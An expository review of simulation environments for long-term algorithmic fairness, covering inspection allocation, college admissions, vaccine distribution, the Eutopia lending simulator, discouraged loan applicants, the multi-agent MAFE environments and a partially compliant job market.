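The result does not survive a change in the number of sites. Yu and colleagues first tested the greedy policy with six inspectors, five sites and *d* = 0.1, and then with ten sites. In the ten-site version the average incident rate rose out of control. The arithmetic of the feedback rule suggests why. This table shows how the sum of all the sites' rates changes in one round, provided that no rate reaches zero:

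| | 5 sites | 10 sites |
|---|---|---|
| All six inspectors at one site | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Inspectors spread as widely as possible | −0.6 | −0.2 |

Even a badly concentrated policy lowers the total when there are five sites, but with ten, sending everyone to one site makes things worse because the other nine deteriorate in the meantime. Yu and colleagues observed that the greedy policy tended to do this, concentrating on one site after another.

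Their results also show a weakness in the fairness measure. In the ten-site version, the failing greedy policy scored as fairer than two of the policies Yu and colleagues trained, although it let incidents multiply. A policy that finds 10% of incidents at every site has a gap of zero, so it scores as fairer than one with a gap of 20 points that finds 70% at some sites and 90% at others, even though every site is worse off under the first policy.

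The reward has a similar problem. Yu and colleagues give the decision-maker points for incidents found and subtract points for incidents missed, so it earns nothing when there are no incidents. In the five-site version, one policy drove the incident rates to zero early in the run and scored poorly as a result. Other policies scored better by keeping the rates high enough to leave incidents to find, even though most people would want a problem like rat infestations eliminated.

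An earlier paper, *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (Elzayn, 2018), tested an allocation algorithm on real records of crime incidents in Philadelphia. Such records can help set the starting rates, but they are less useful for setting *d*, the amount by which a visit reduces later incidents. Estimating *d* requires comparing similar places with and without visits, and the records omit incidents that nobody reported or discovered.

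### Applicants who can pay for a higher score

In the admissions environment, applicants respond to the rule used to judge them. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes students who can change their features at different costs, for instance by taking preparation courses. The college sees the resulting test score, not the one the student would have had otherwise.

Suppose that students with a true score of 60 or more will graduate. Everyone in group 1 can afford a course that adds 10 points, and nobody in group 2 can. If the cut-off is 60, students from group 1 with true scores of 50 to 59 take the course, get in and later fail. The college notices the failures and raises the cut-off to 70. Now every decision in group 1 is correct, because students with true scores from 60 to 69 can reach the cut-off by taking the course and those below 60 cannot. In group 2, the college rejects everyone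 with a true score from 60 to 69, although they are qualified. If group 1 is much larger, the college's overall accuracy has improved.

The stricter rule also forces qualified students in group 1 to pay for a course they did not need at the old cut-off. A group's "social burden" is the average cost its members must pay to get in.

Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues built a version of this environment with more feedback between rounds than the 2020 original. The state consists of each applicant's group, test score and a hidden budget. In each of 1,000 steps, the college admits or rejects one applicant, who may first have paid to raise the score. Payments use up the budget, so the population has less to spend in later steps. Graduation depends only on the true score.

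A college that trained a classifier for accuracy admitted almost all the applicants from group 1 who would have graduated, but only 53% of those from group 2. The social burden was 1.32 for group 1 and 1.45 for group 2. Two policies trained with a fairness term added to the reward admitted at least 99% of future graduates in each group, and their average returns were 191 and 197, close to the classifier's 195. A college that tracked only its own return would therefore have had no reason to notice that it was rejecting almost half the qualified applicants in group 2.

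All of this assumes that preparation raises the score but teaches nothing. If a course also improves a student's chance of graduating, some of the preparation modeled as manipulation is education, and a high cut-off does some good by encouraging it. Unequal budgets would still matter, because they would give students unequal access to learning.

### One vaccine at a time

*Fair treatment allocations in social networks* (Atwood, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2019) uses the toolkit to simulate an epidemic in which treating one person protects others. The state consists of a network of contacts and whether each person is susceptible, infected or recovered. In each round the decision-maker either gives someone a vaccine or saves it. Vaccination makes a susceptible person immune and has no direct effect on anyone else.

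The feedback is the spread of the disease. If each infected contact passes it on with probability *τ*, a susceptible person with *n* infected contacts catches it in that round with probability

1 − (1 − *τ*)ⁿ

With *τ* = 0.5, one infected contact means a 50% risk and two mean 75%. Infected people recover with a fixed probability per round.

The simplest conflict between efficiency and fairness arises when the first patient has one contact leading to each of two communities and only one vaccine is available. Vaccinating the contact who leads to the larger community minimises infections. If the communities have 20 and 10 members, this always leaves the 10 people in the smaller one exposed. Tossing a coin would give both communities the same chance of protection but leave 15 people exposed on average.

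Atwood and colleagues then consider 11 people in a line, each in contact only with their immediate neighbours. The person in the middle is most at risk and the two at the ends least. If the decision-maker has to use the single vaccine before anyone falls ill, no plan gives all 11 the same expected number of sick days, even with a lottery. If the decision-maker can wait to see who falls ill first, such a plan exists. It leads to more illness on average than the most efficient plan, but nobody does worse under it than if the vaccine went to a random person.

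Atwood and colleagues also simulated larger networks of 100 people, a few of whom had very many contacts, and gave one vaccine per round to the most central person. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of three definitions of "central", such as having the most contacts. The most surprising result was that people of middling centrality ended up worst off. They have enough contacts to catch the disease fairly easily, but not enough to be vaccinated early.

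The pattern appeared again in a real network, the recorded friendships of 34 members of a karate club. Without vaccines, the simulated epidemic caused a total of 58 sick days, and more central members tended to be at greater risk. Vaccinating central members first cut the total to between 25 and 26 days under all three definitions, and everyone's risk fell somewhat. The highest remaining risk shifted to members of intermediate centrality.

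An audit of groups could easily miss this. The club splits into two communities, and one did slightly better than the other both with and without vaccination. That comparison does not show how members with intermediate centrality fared, and an auditor would not normally treat them as a group. A simulator records every individual's outcome, so a researcher who thinks to sort the results by centrality can look for such people afterwards.

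Atwood and colleagues call the work exploratory. Their decision-maker knows everyone's contacts and current health. They say such policies are not worth pursuing in practice for now, because real networks are uncertain and vaccines are difficult to deliver so precisely. They also trained a policy by trial and error on the karate network. It strongly favoured one community and did not beat the simple rule of vaccinating central people first, so they draw few conclusions from it.

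### Toy examples that became a benchmark

The original code, released by Srinivasan and her colleagues, is probably no longer in active development. It was last changed on 8 March 2023, according to an April 2025 record of the repository. Its latest listed version, 0.1.1, updated it to work with OpenAI Gym 0.19.0, and it is not an officially supported Google product, according to its documentation. OpenAI Gym is now deprecated, so Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues rewrote the environments for its successor, Gymnasium.

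The toolkit's models have stayed in use longer than its code. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues call the toolkit the only well-established benchmark in its area. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the loan, attention and epidemic problems to train and test policies. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) uses a simpler form of the attention problem to test a monitor that checks, as an allocation program runs, whether incidents at two sites are similarly likely to be discovered. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) extends the loan problem with changes in applicants' qualifications that are unrelated to the bank's decisions, and also uses data from Lending Club, an online lender. In 2026 Valdrighi and colleagues used a similar lending model with ten score levels to study selective labels.

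*Fairness Is Not Static* describes its models as toy examples. It claims that analysing a fixed dataset or a single step gives an incomplete picture of a policy's long-term effects, and it recommends simulation as a key tool for completing that picture. Toy examples are enough to support the first claim, because a single case can show that equal rates each year do not guarantee equal rates overall. The example with 400 applicants per group shows this regardless of how real banks behave.

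The finding that equal opportunity widens the credit gap holds for one set of starting scores, score changes and repayment probabilities, and the rebuilt version suggests the opposite on a different measure. *What Hides behind Unfairness?* notes that a user can choose starting states and parameters that put different groups ahead or make them fare alike. Someone advising a real bank would have to know which environment resembled its customers, and the toolkit provides no way to find out.

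It is reasonable to recommend simulation as a way to discover what might go wrong. A bank could learn from the lending study that it should track defaults among the extra borrowers and add up its true positive rates over several years. To learn how many points its own policy would add to the gap, the bank would also have to calibrate the transition rule on its own borrowers and validate the output against later results.

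The environments also have limits as benchmarks. When a new method outperforms an old one in them, it does so under feedback rules that researchers chose for their simplicity. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues acknowledge that such simplified problems may not capture real-world complexities and that more sophisticated benchmarks are needed. Papers also alter the environments, for example by adding sites or hidden traits, so results for "the lending environment" in two different papers may not be comparable.

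## Applicants who stop applying: Eutopia and related models

In ML-fairness-gym's lending model, a refused applicant can return in a later round, unaffected by the refusal. Many real people give up or never apply. Fortune (2025) reported that 8.5% of respondents to a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey that February had needed credit but had not applied because they expected a refusal. That was the highest share since the survey began in 2013. The economist Ladeira puts the share of US households discouraged from applying in 2019 at 13 to 18%, close to the 11 to 23% whom lenders turned down.

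People may also start applying again when their chances improve. In the New York Fed's *SCE Credit Access Survey* (2026), the rejection rate for June was 16.1%, down from 23.1% a year earlier, and application rates were the highest since October 2021. But a stronger economy could explain both changes.

Once applications depend on past decisions, a bank can approve two groups at the same rate and still give one of them most of the loans. It also loses information about the group that has stopped applying.

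### How a lender stops learning

A bank's model can become badly wrong even if everyone keeps applying. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that a bank that retrains its model only on accepted applicants can end up as far from the right model as the model's settings allow.

The example has two types of applicant, a common type (90% of applicants) and a rare type (10%), and all of them would repay. The model has one adjustable number, which can be zero or positive. The higher it is, the more confidently the model predicts that the rare type will repay and the common type will default. Training on all applicants would set the number to zero, which treats the types alike. But if the number starts slightly above zero, the bank approves only the rare type, all of whom repay, and retraining on their data raises the number to its maximum.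 The model then predicts default for the common type with as much confidence as it can, and the bank has no data to contradict this because it has not lent to any of them.

As a remedy, Valdrighi and colleagues propose assuming a range for each refused applicant's chance of repaying and training against the worst case within it. In their lending experiments, this worked nearly as well as training with every applicant's outcome known. However, the method needs the refused applicants' details, which a bank can take from their application forms, and it has no form for people who never apply.

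*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) analyses a feedback loop in which people leave because a model is often wrong about them. A model fitted to the current users works better for the larger group, so the smaller group loses members faster and has even less influence on the next model. This can happen even when the model satisfies equal opportunity or demographic parity.

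### Eutopia, block by block

Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, built a lending simulator in which the bank's decisions affect who applies next. It simulates 12,000 men and 12,000 women and runs each step through three blocks.

Before deciding on a loan, the bank sees the applicant's wealth, sex, loan request and estimated creditworthiness, along with each group's average wealth, application rate and past default rate. Its policy gives the applicant a probability of approval, and the program approves the loan at random with that probability.

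**Evaluation.** The program then determines whether each approved applicant repays. On a typical loan of $30,000, the bank earns 18% interest, or $5,400, if the borrower repays. The borrower has invested the money at a return of 35% and keeps the other 17%, or $5,100. If the borrower defaults, the bank loses the full $30,000 and the borrower loses nothing. The bank therefore breaks even at a default risk of about 15%. At a risk of 25%, the borrower gains $3,825 on average and the bank loses $3,450.

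**Social dynamics.** The program updates everyone's wealth and works out who applies next. It uses a Hawkes process, in which each event briefly raises the rate of further events, as an earthquake brings aftershocks. The rate of applications from a group is

base rate + 0.3 × (sum over the group's past approvals of e^(−2 × time since approval))

A group's base rate is proportional to 1 + 2 × (group's mean wealth ÷ overall mean − 1), but it never falls below a quarter of its normal level. If men are 10% richer than average and women 10% poorer, the base rates are in the ratio 1.2 to 0.8, so men apply 50% more often. Within each group, people the bank rates as more creditworthy also apply more often.

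A refusal has no direct effect on applications. It discourages people only by adding no approval and no wealth. With these constants, ten approvals directly produce only about one extra application, so nearly all the feedback must come from relative wealth. Palit and colleagues call this the Matthew effect, in which an advantage tends to bring further advantages.

The effect is very strong in this simulator. Women start $13,200 poorer than men on average. If the bank approves every applicant, men's wealth grows about ten times as fast as women's, and the gap eventually exceeds $3.2 million per person. The sums are this large because a run lasts 3,000 episodes of 200 steps each, and people take out hundreds of loans and never age. The results can indicate the direction of the rules' effects, but they are not forecasts of anyone's wealth.

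### What is real and what is assumed

| Part of the simulator | Source |
|---|---|
| Age, education, working hours, capital gains and losses, sex | The UCI Adult dataset, an extract from the 1994 US census |
| Starting wealth, $10,000 to $200,000 | Calculated from each person's predicted chance of earning over $50,000 |
| Default risk | Assumed: from 5% for the richest in each group to 25% for the poorest |
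| Loan sizes, interest and investment returns | Assumed |
| Effect of wealth and approvals on applications | Assumed |

Eutopia uses no lending records, and even its starting wealth is a rescaled prediction about income. The program assigns default risks by rank within each group, so men and women are equally risky overall, although women are poorer. A bank that cares only about profit therefore has little reason to approve one sex more often than the other. In the lending models described earlier, the groups differed in their chance of repaying, and that difference made the fairness rules costly.

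### Six objectives for the bank

The bank's policy maximises profit plus a weighted fairness term. Palit and colleagues vary what the term measures and how it combines the two groups.

The measure is either mean wealth ("equality of outcome") or the true positive rate (equal opportunity). The fairness term is then one of these:

- the sum of the two groups' figures, which the bank tries to raise ("social welfare")
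- the figure for the worse-off group, which it also tries to raise ("Rawlsian max-min")
- the difference between the groups, which it tries to reduce ("fairness Lagrangian")

The weight normally adjusts automatically after each episode, rising if the bank has missed a set target and falling if the bank has met it. For equal opportunity with the difference penalised, the target is a gap of at most 10 percentage points between the true positive rates.

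The true positive rate is unusual here because it covers only people whom the program labels creditworthy at the start, based on a predicted chance of at least 50% of earning over $50,000. Everyone in Eutopia repays at least 75% of the time, so many reliable borrowers lack this label, and the equal-opportunity objectives don't reward the bank for approving them.

Palit and colleagues trained two main kinds of learner on each objective. The ordinary one treats the population as fixed. In five of the six cases it ended up approving nearly everyone, with a wealth gap above 3,100 (in thousands of dollars). The performative one also calculates how its decisions will change wealth and applications. These are its averages over ten runs, again in units of $1,000:

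| Objective | Bank's profit (millions) | Wealth gap | Never got a loan (men / women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181, men ahead | not reported |
| Equal opportunity: sum | 6.76 | 535, men ahead | 25% / 17% |
| Equal opportunity: worse-off group | 6.71 | 208, men ahead | 26% / 15% |
| Equal opportunity: difference | 7.44 | 1,087, men ahead | 24% / 21% |
| Outcome: sum | 4.72 | 1,956, women ahead | 6% / 0% |
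| Outcome: worse-off group | 1.27 | 3,082, women ahead | 0% / 0% |
| Outcome: difference, self-adjusting weight | 1.30 | 72, men ahead | 0% / 0% |
| Outcome: difference, fixed weight | 4.91 | 46.5, men ahead | 1% / 1% |

### Equal approval rates, unequal numbers of loans

When the bank penalised differences in true positive rates, it approved 65% of applications from each group. But men filed 5.8 million applications and women 1.5 million, so the average man received 318 loans and the average woman 80. The share of women who got a loan in a given episode peaked early and then fell to 1.8%, while the share of men rose to 12%.

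The bank met its equal-opportunity target within the first few dozen episodes. The weight then dropped to its minimum and stayed there for more than 93% of the run, so the bank was maximising almost nothing but profit. This is why the result is so close to the profit-only row. The two sexes are equally risky by design, so a profit-seeking bank already treats them much alike and needs to change little to meet the fairness rule.

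Under all three equal-opportunity objectives, between 15 and 26% of each sex, not just the poorer one, never received a loan. The bank loses money on roughly the riskier half of each sex, and a rule that limits differences between the sexes does not require it to lend to those applicants.

### What it costs to penalise the wealth gap

Penalising the difference in wealth gave the smallest gap in the table and left almost nobody without a loan. Palit and colleagues report that the bank kept two-thirds of the maximum profit (4.91 million out of 7.50 million), but this was in a special version with the weight fixed at 1.87. With the self-adjusting weight that the other objectives used, the bank kept only 17%.

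With the self-adjusting weight, the bank approved about three-quarters of applications from each group, and 14.5% of its loans defaulted. With the fixed weight, it approved 59% of men's applications and 58% of women's, and 11 to 12% of its loans defaulted. The fixed-weight bank made money by choosing safer borrowers, and it kept the gap down by approving both groups at nearly the same rate. But its loans were less evenly spread within each group, with the most-served tenth receiving about a fifth of them. Palit and colleagues did not try a fixed weight with the equal-opportunity objectives, so the comparison somewhat favours the outcome objective.

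The averages also make the gap look smaller than it is in a typical run, because men end ahead in some runs and women in others, and these differences partly cancel. With the self-adjusting weight, the gap between the averages is 72, but the average size of the gap in a single run is 252. Even the best result, a gap of 46.5, is larger in dollars than the starting gap of 13.2, though it is small compared with the roughly 750 that the average person gained.

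The other two outcome objectives did badly on the wealth gap, and worse than equal opportunity. When the bank aimed to help the worse-off group, women overtook men. By about the thousandth episode the policy was approving nearly everyone, and the application rule then kept women ahead, with 790 loans each against 80 for men. The result therefore supports penalising a wealth gap in either direction, but not using outcome objectives in general.

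A third learner, soft actor-critic, complicates the claim that the bank must anticipate how people will respond. It treats the population as fixed, yet with a penalty on the wealth difference it achieved a smaller gap (8) and a higher profit (5.26 million) than the performative learner. Palit and colleagues set it aside as a baseline because it settled on nearly the same cut-off whatever its objective. It approved about 53% of men and 55% of women both with the wealth penalty and under equal opportunity, but the gap under equal opportunity was about 1,500. Presumably small differences in timing, or differences hidden by rounding, grow large under the application rule.

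### A gap that shrinks because people leave

In Eutopia, women apply less because they have fallen behind in wealth. People can also stop applying because they feel cheated, and this can make a policy look fairer than it is. Suppose a bank refuses 20 of 100 applicants in group A and 50 of 100 in group B. Of those refused, 5 in group A and 40 in group B stop applying. The next year, the bank makes the same decision about everyone who returns. Its refusal rates are now almost equal, at 16% in group A and 17% in group B.

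| | Year one: A | Year one: B | Year two: A | Year two: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | 95 | 60 |
| Approved | 80 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 50% | 84% | 83% |
| Approved, as a share of the original 100 | 80% | 50% | 80% | 50% |

The gap in approval rates falls from 30 points to 1, although nobody who was refused has received a loan. An equal-opportunity check can go wrong in the same way. If 60 people in group B would repay and the bank approves 45 of them, the true positive rate is 75%. Once the other 15 stop applying, the rate is 100%. This is survivorship bias, the error of looking only at those who remain. An auditor can avoid it here by following the original applicants, as the last row does, but that row still leaves out anyone who never applied.

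Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term effects of fairness metrics on population dynamics*, a workshop paper, simulate this process with 1,000 artificial applicants over five rounds. Each applicant has ten fixed contacts, eight of them from the same group, and can see whether the bank approved them. After a refusal, an applicant stops applying if any of these is true:

- The applicant would have repaid, and the bank also refused them in the previous round.
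- Among the applicant's contacts, the bank refused a larger share of the applicant's own group than of the other group.
- The applicant would have defaulted.

The first two count as perceived unfairness, and the third does not. These are the results after five rounds:

| Bank's rule | Still applying | Difference between groups (points) | Long-term unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 15.0% | 14.0 | 0.244 |
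| Equal opportunity | 22.4% | 3.6 | 0.329 |
| Demographic parity | 18.0% | 2.8 | 0.610 |
| Long-term counterfactual fairness | 24.2% | 1.6 | 0.053 |

The last rule requires a person's chance of approval in a future round to be the same as if they belonged to the other group. The unfairness measure tracks how far the groups' outcomes diverge as their features change over time, where zero is perfectly fair.

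For the bank that seeks only accuracy, Dankloff and colleagues find less long-term unfairness when people can leave than when everyone has to stay. This survivorship effect makes the rise in unfairness look smaller, but measured unfairness still increases from 0.096 in the first round to 0.244 in the fifth.

The retention figures can mislead in a similar way. Under the same bank, the difference between the groups' retention rates fell from 26.6 percentage points in round two to 14.0 in round five because few applicants in either group were left. If the groups were equally large, these figures mean that 84% of the advantaged group and 57% of the disadvantaged group were still applying in round two, compared with 22% and 8% in round five. Members of the disadvantaged group went from being about two-thirds as likely as members of the advantaged group to remain to being about a third as likely.

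Two design choices limit what the model can show about fairness rules. In every round, the features of the advantaged group improve by 1.0 and those of the disadvantaged group by 0.2, whatever the bank decides, so part of the divergence is built in. The rule that performed best accounts for such future changes, and it comes from the same earlier paper as the unfairness measure. Because of the third reason for leaving, the departures also include people whom the bank was right to refuse. Dankloff and colleagues don't report how many left for each reason.

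### Why people actually keep applying

Both simulators assume a rule for when people apply. In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Fairness Perceptions and Retention in Repeated Interactions*, Gemalmaz and Yin (2022) tested such behaviour on real people, who played small-business owners in an online game. Players could apply for a loan in up to ten rounds. Each application cost 50 coins, and each approval paid 100. After each round, players saw the bank's decision about them and how it had treated a "red" and a "blue" group.

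In the first experiment, with 809 people, one version of the bank treated the groups alike and another favoured the red group. Overall, players stayed equally long with either bank, but players the biased bank disfavoured applied for about 0.7 fewer rounds than players facing the fair bank.

This could have been a reaction to the unfairness or to worse odds. The second experiment, with 636 people, separated the two. Every player was in the red group and had the same odds, while the blue group got better, equal or worse treatment. Players stayed for almost the same number of rounds in all three cases. Combining both experiments, Gemalmaz and Yin found that a player whose chance of approval was 10 percentage points higher applied for about 0.4 more rounds.

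These results support the idea that frequent refusals drive people away. They count against the second reason for leaving in Dankloff and colleagues' model, which is that people quit because their contacts in the other group do better. They do not test Eutopia's main assumption, that richer groups apply more often.

The game's payoffs may have pushed players to look at their own odds. Applying was profitable only if the chance of approval was above 50%, and players with low credit scores had a 20 to 40% chance. The groups were also arbitrary colours, and people might respond more strongly to a bank that seems to disfavour their race or sex.

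Real loan applications suggest that groups can respond differently to refusal. Caglayan, Talavera and colleagues (2020), in *What does not kill us makes us stronger*, studied half a million observations from a Chinese online lending platform between 2010 and 2018. After a failed application, women were less likely than men to try again, and more educated people were less likely than others. Borrowers with better credit scores were more likely to reapply. Eutopia gives men and women the same response to approvals. If women are more easily discouraged, equal refusal rates could lead to unequal numbers of applications even if wealth had no effect.

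### Should a lender equalise decisions or outcomes?

Palit and colleagues conclude that long-term fairness requires equalising outcomes and that equalising decisions is not enough. The second claim holds under any response rule that leads the groups to apply at different rates. The number of loans a group receives is its number of applications times its approval rate, and a rule about approval rates doesn't control the number of applications.

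The first half depends much more on the assumptions. In Eutopia, the richer group applies more, so equal approval rates widen the gap. If poorer people instead applied more often because they needed credit more, equal approval rates would give the poorer group more loans. Every loan raises expected wealth in this simulator, so that group would catch up without any penalty on the gap. Surveys could show which assumption is closer to the truth for a given kind of credit, but Palit and colleagues do not calibrate their assumption to survey data.

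The gap also depends on the strength of the effects of approvals and repaid loans. Doubling these effects raised the average gap under the self-adjusting outcome objective from 252 to 1,201, and it stayed under control in only some runs. Halving them lowered the average gap to 96.

Eutopia also leaves out the main danger of lending more to a disadvantaged group, which is that loans can harm borrowers who are likely to default. In Liu and colleagues' model, a loan lowers the borrower's expected score if the chance of repayment is below two-thirds. In Eutopia, everyone has at least a 75% chance of repaying, and borrowers lose nothing if they default. A bank that raises women's wealth by approving more women can therefore lose money but cannot harm them. If borrowers were riskier and lost wealth when they defaulted, approving more women could also harm them.

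The two simulators give conflicting results even for equal opportunity. In Eutopia it left women applying about a quarter as often as men. In Dankloff and colleagues' model it reduced the difference in who kept applying from 14.0 points to 3.6. The models differ in many ways, but a likely reason is that refusals drive people out in one, while relative wealth mostly determines who keeps applying in the other. If Gemalmaz and Yin are right that people respond mainly to their own chance of approval, keeping both groups applying would mean equalising their approval rates, which is demographic parity.

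A bank that tried to equalise outcomes would face practical problems too. Eutopia's simulated bank is given the average wealth of all men and all women, including those who never apply, and its performative learner plans using the simulator's response rules. A real bank would have to estimate both. It might also have to treat similar applicants differently at different times. Under the self-adjusting objective, women's cumulative approval rate was about 35 percentage points above men's around episode 200, but men's was 12 points above women's around episode 1,500.

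A less drastic option would be to keep the same approval standard for everyone and encourage applications directly, for example by inviting people to reapply once they are likely to qualify. Neither simulator includes this option.

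## When several institutions decide: MAFE and a simulated job market

The simulators described so far contain one decision-maker, but a person's outcome often depends on several institutions in turn. Suppose an insurer offers cover on the same terms in two regions, and 90% of people in each region accept. An audit of the insurer finds no gap between the regions. Then 40 insured people in each region need a hospital bed, but region A has 40 free beds and region B has 20. Hospitals in both regions rank patients by the same rule, so an audit of the ranking finds no gap either. But half of region B's insured patients get no bed because of an earlier decision about where to build hospitals, which neither audit covered.

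*MAFE* (Multi-Agent Fair Environments), by Lazri, Nakra and colleagues (2025), presents three simulators for problems of this kind, covering healthcare, lending and higher education. Each agent has its own actions and sees only part of the population's data. The transition rule depends on all the agents' combined actions.

The simulators also return counts instead of finished scores. For example, a hospital's "reward component" is the number of deaths and the number of people in each step. A government's "fairness component" is the same two numbers for each region. The user decides how to combine the counts, for instance into rates over a whole run.

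### The healthcare environment, step by step

The artificial population comes from 2014 to 2016 answers to the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a US health survey. Everyone starts healthy and lives in one of four regions. Each run lasts 100 steps and has three agents: an insurer, a hospital system and a central planner.

1. The insurer sets a premium for each person, up to $1,000. The person accepts or declines, depending on the premium, family income and household size.
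2. The planner divides its budget between insurance subsidies, public health, new hospital beds and savings, and splits the first three among the regions. Poorer people get larger subsidies.
3. Some healthy people fall ill.
4. The hospital agent ranks the people waiting for a bed, and each region's free beds go to those highest in the ranking.
5. Some illnesses end, in recovery or death. New people replace the dead.

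The hospital agent acts at every step and sees only the people waiting. The insurer and the planner see everyone but act only every sixth step.

The chance that a healthy person falls ill in a given step is

0.4 × (1 if uninsured, 0 if insured) + 0.08 × health score

where the score runs from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). An insured person in the best health has an 8% risk, and an insured person in the worst health has a 40% risk. Without insurance, the risks are 48% and 80%. Losing insurance is therefore worse for a person in this model than going from the best health to the worst. Lazri and colleagues used the survey to estimate people's health scores, but they chose the two 0.4s behind this formula themselves (the second is divided by five).

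New beds cost $30 million per project plus $1 million per bed. Ten beds cost $40 million if the planner builds them together and $310 million if it builds them one at a time. Saving up for a larger project is therefore cheaper per bed, but patients may die while the planner waits.

The main measures are the insurer's profit, the share of people insured, the share who fall ill, and mortality. The fairness measures are the standard deviations of the last three across the regions. Mortality here means deaths divided by illnesses that ended. If prevention reduces a region's figures from 10 deaths in 100 illnesses to 5 in 50, its mortality stays at 10%, although five fewer people died. The improvement does appear in the illness rate.

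Some of the formulas printed in the paper can't be right, so anyone rebuilding the model from it would do well to check the published code. The formula for accepting insurance lacks a minus sign and gives negative probabilities. With the printed constants for public health spending, people have a 68% chance of improving in each step if the planner spends nothing and a 69% chance if it spends without limit.

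### Loans and degrees

In the loan environment, the three agents are departments of one bank. One sets the approval cut-off, another decides which approved borrowers get their money first, and the third can reduce instalments to prevent defaults. The groups can differ in approval rates, waiting times and default rates, so a bank could approve both groups at the same rate and still make one wait longer.

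The borrowers come from records of Lending Club, an online lender. The population includes only people who got loans there, so it has the selective-labels problem from the start. A repaid loan adds 100 points to a borrower's credit score and a default subtracts 100, so a loan raises the expected score whenever the chance of repayment is above 50%. In Liu and colleagues' model, that threshold is two-thirds.

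The education environment has four agents: a university's admissions office, its budget office, an employer and a central planner. It uses responses from 2014 to 2016 in IPUMS Higher Ed, a collection of US surveys. The data help predict a student's initial grades, but the effects of support are assumed. A full scholarship directly adds 0.1 to the initial grade average, and a mentor adds 0.3.

In all three environments, Lazri and colleagues resampled the data to widen the differences between groups, so the sizes of the simulated gaps are not estimates of real ones.

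### What the agents learned

Lazri and colleagues first switched on one intervention at a time and compared the results with a run without it, using five random seeds. Hospital beds, universal insurance and unlimited public health spending each reduced mortality. Debt relief of 20% raised borrowers' qualification scores, and scholarships and mentoring raised graduation rates. These tests are closer to verification than validation. The simulator sets an insured person's risk of illness 40 percentage points lower, so if universal insurance hadn't helped, that would have pointed to a bug.

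They then trained the agents with an algorithm called F-MACEM. It draws random settings for all the agents' policies, runs a whole episode with each draw, keeps the best-scoring 20%, and draws the next settings around those. Training takes 40 rounds of 100 episodes. All the agents share one score, a weighted sum of the rewards minus the gaps between groups.

In healthcare, the insurer learned to charge close to the $1,000 maximum, and the planner put most of its money into public health and premium subsidies. The subsidies kept insurance affordable, but they also supported the insurer's profit with public money. That profit counts towards the shared score, while the cost to taxpayers does not. Customers in the model may also be unusually willing to pay. If the formula's missing minus sign is restored and it uses annual income, a family of four with an income of $40,000 a year would almost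 always accept a monthly premium of $1,000 per person, or $48,000 a year.

In the loan environment, the bank learned to approve nearly everyone and limit defaults by reducing instalments. A simpler search over fixed policies had also produced a policy of approving everyone, with an instalment adjustment of 0.12 for the advantaged group and 0.18 for the disadvantaged one. Training any one department improved on this fixed policy, and training all three together gave the best result. An audit of the approval cut-off alone would miss most of this bank's policy, because approving everyone leaves no gap in approvals.

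F-MACEM also did much better in the full loan environment than F-MAPPO and F-MADDPG, two standard learning algorithms with fairness terms added. Those two learn from a score after every step, whereas F-MACEM learns from totals over the whole episode. The comparison favours F-MACEM because the researchers also defined fairness using whole-episode totals. In a simplified version of the environment, where each borrower's history is a single event, all three algorithms learned steadily.

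*MAFE* describes "critical trade-offs between fairness, performance, and coordination" in its abstract, but its experiment on this question found only a slight trade-off. Rewards fell sharply only when fairness had far more weight than everything else. One reason may be that the agents' interests overlap. In the healthcare environment, for example, an insurer makes more money when people are insured and healthy.

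Another likely reason is that the agents are all trained to improve the same score. An insurer and a hospital system trained this way behave like branches of a single institution. Lazri and colleagues acknowledge that real institutions may have conflicting interests. Their framework lets each agent have its own goal, but they did not test this.

### A job market where only some employers comply

*Fair Machine Learning Under Partial Compliance* (Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton, 2021) simulates a job market in which some employers adopt a fairness rule and others don't. The market has 50 employers, and each hires 10 people per round. In each round, 1,250 new applicants arrive, and every applicant in the market applies to one employer. Applicants leave when they are hired or after ten rounds without success. Each has a score for perceived skill, and group B's average is 0.3 standard deviations below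 group A's. The model uses no real data, and Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton do not present it as a realistic picture of a labour market.

An employer follows one of three rules:

- **Scores only:** it hires the ten highest scorers.
- **Market-wide parity:** group B's share of its hires matches group B's share of all applicants in the market.
- **Local parity:** group B's share of its hires matches group B's share of the people who applied to that employer.

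When every employer uses only scores, members of group B are about 0.75 times as likely to be hired as members of group A. If group B makes up a quarter of the applicants, it gets about 20% of the jobs instead of 25%.

If half the employers adopt market-wide parity and people apply at random, group B gets 25% of the jobs at these employers and 20% at the rest, or 22.5% overall, which is half the possible gain. But group B has better chances at the employers that adopted parity, and group A at the others, so people have a reason to change where they apply. The following invented figures show one possible result.

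| | Market-wide parity | Scores only |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants, group A | 255 − 30 = 225 | 255 |
| Applicants, group B | 100 | 60 |
| Hired, group A | 90 | 102 |
| Hired, group B | 30 | 18 |
| Hiring rate, group A | 40% | 40% |
| Hiring rate, group B | 30% | 30% |
| Group B's share of hires | 25% | 15% |

Each group now has the same chance of a job at compliant employers as at the others, so nobody has a reason to move any more. Group B has 48 of the 240 jobs (20%), the same share as before any employer complied. The compliant employers give group B a quarter of their jobs however many of its members apply, while the others get fewer applicants from group B and hire fewer of them.

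### How much compliance is enough?

Dai and colleagues simulated this movement by having each group shift a little, after every round, towards the type of employer that had accepted more of its members. These are the results once the market had settled:

| Rule at compliant employers | Group B's share of applicants | Progress towards equal hiring rates |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide parity | 25% | About half by 80% compliance, the rest from the last 20% |
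| Market-wide parity | 50% | None until 80% compliance |
| Local parity | 25% | None until 20% compliance, complete by about 30% |
| Local parity | 50% | None until about 40% compliance, complete by about 50% |

When people applied at random, progress was proportional to compliance. When they had a slight, fixed preference for employers that favoured their group, market-wide parity always brought less than proportional progress. Local parity could bring more when group B was a quarter of the applicants.

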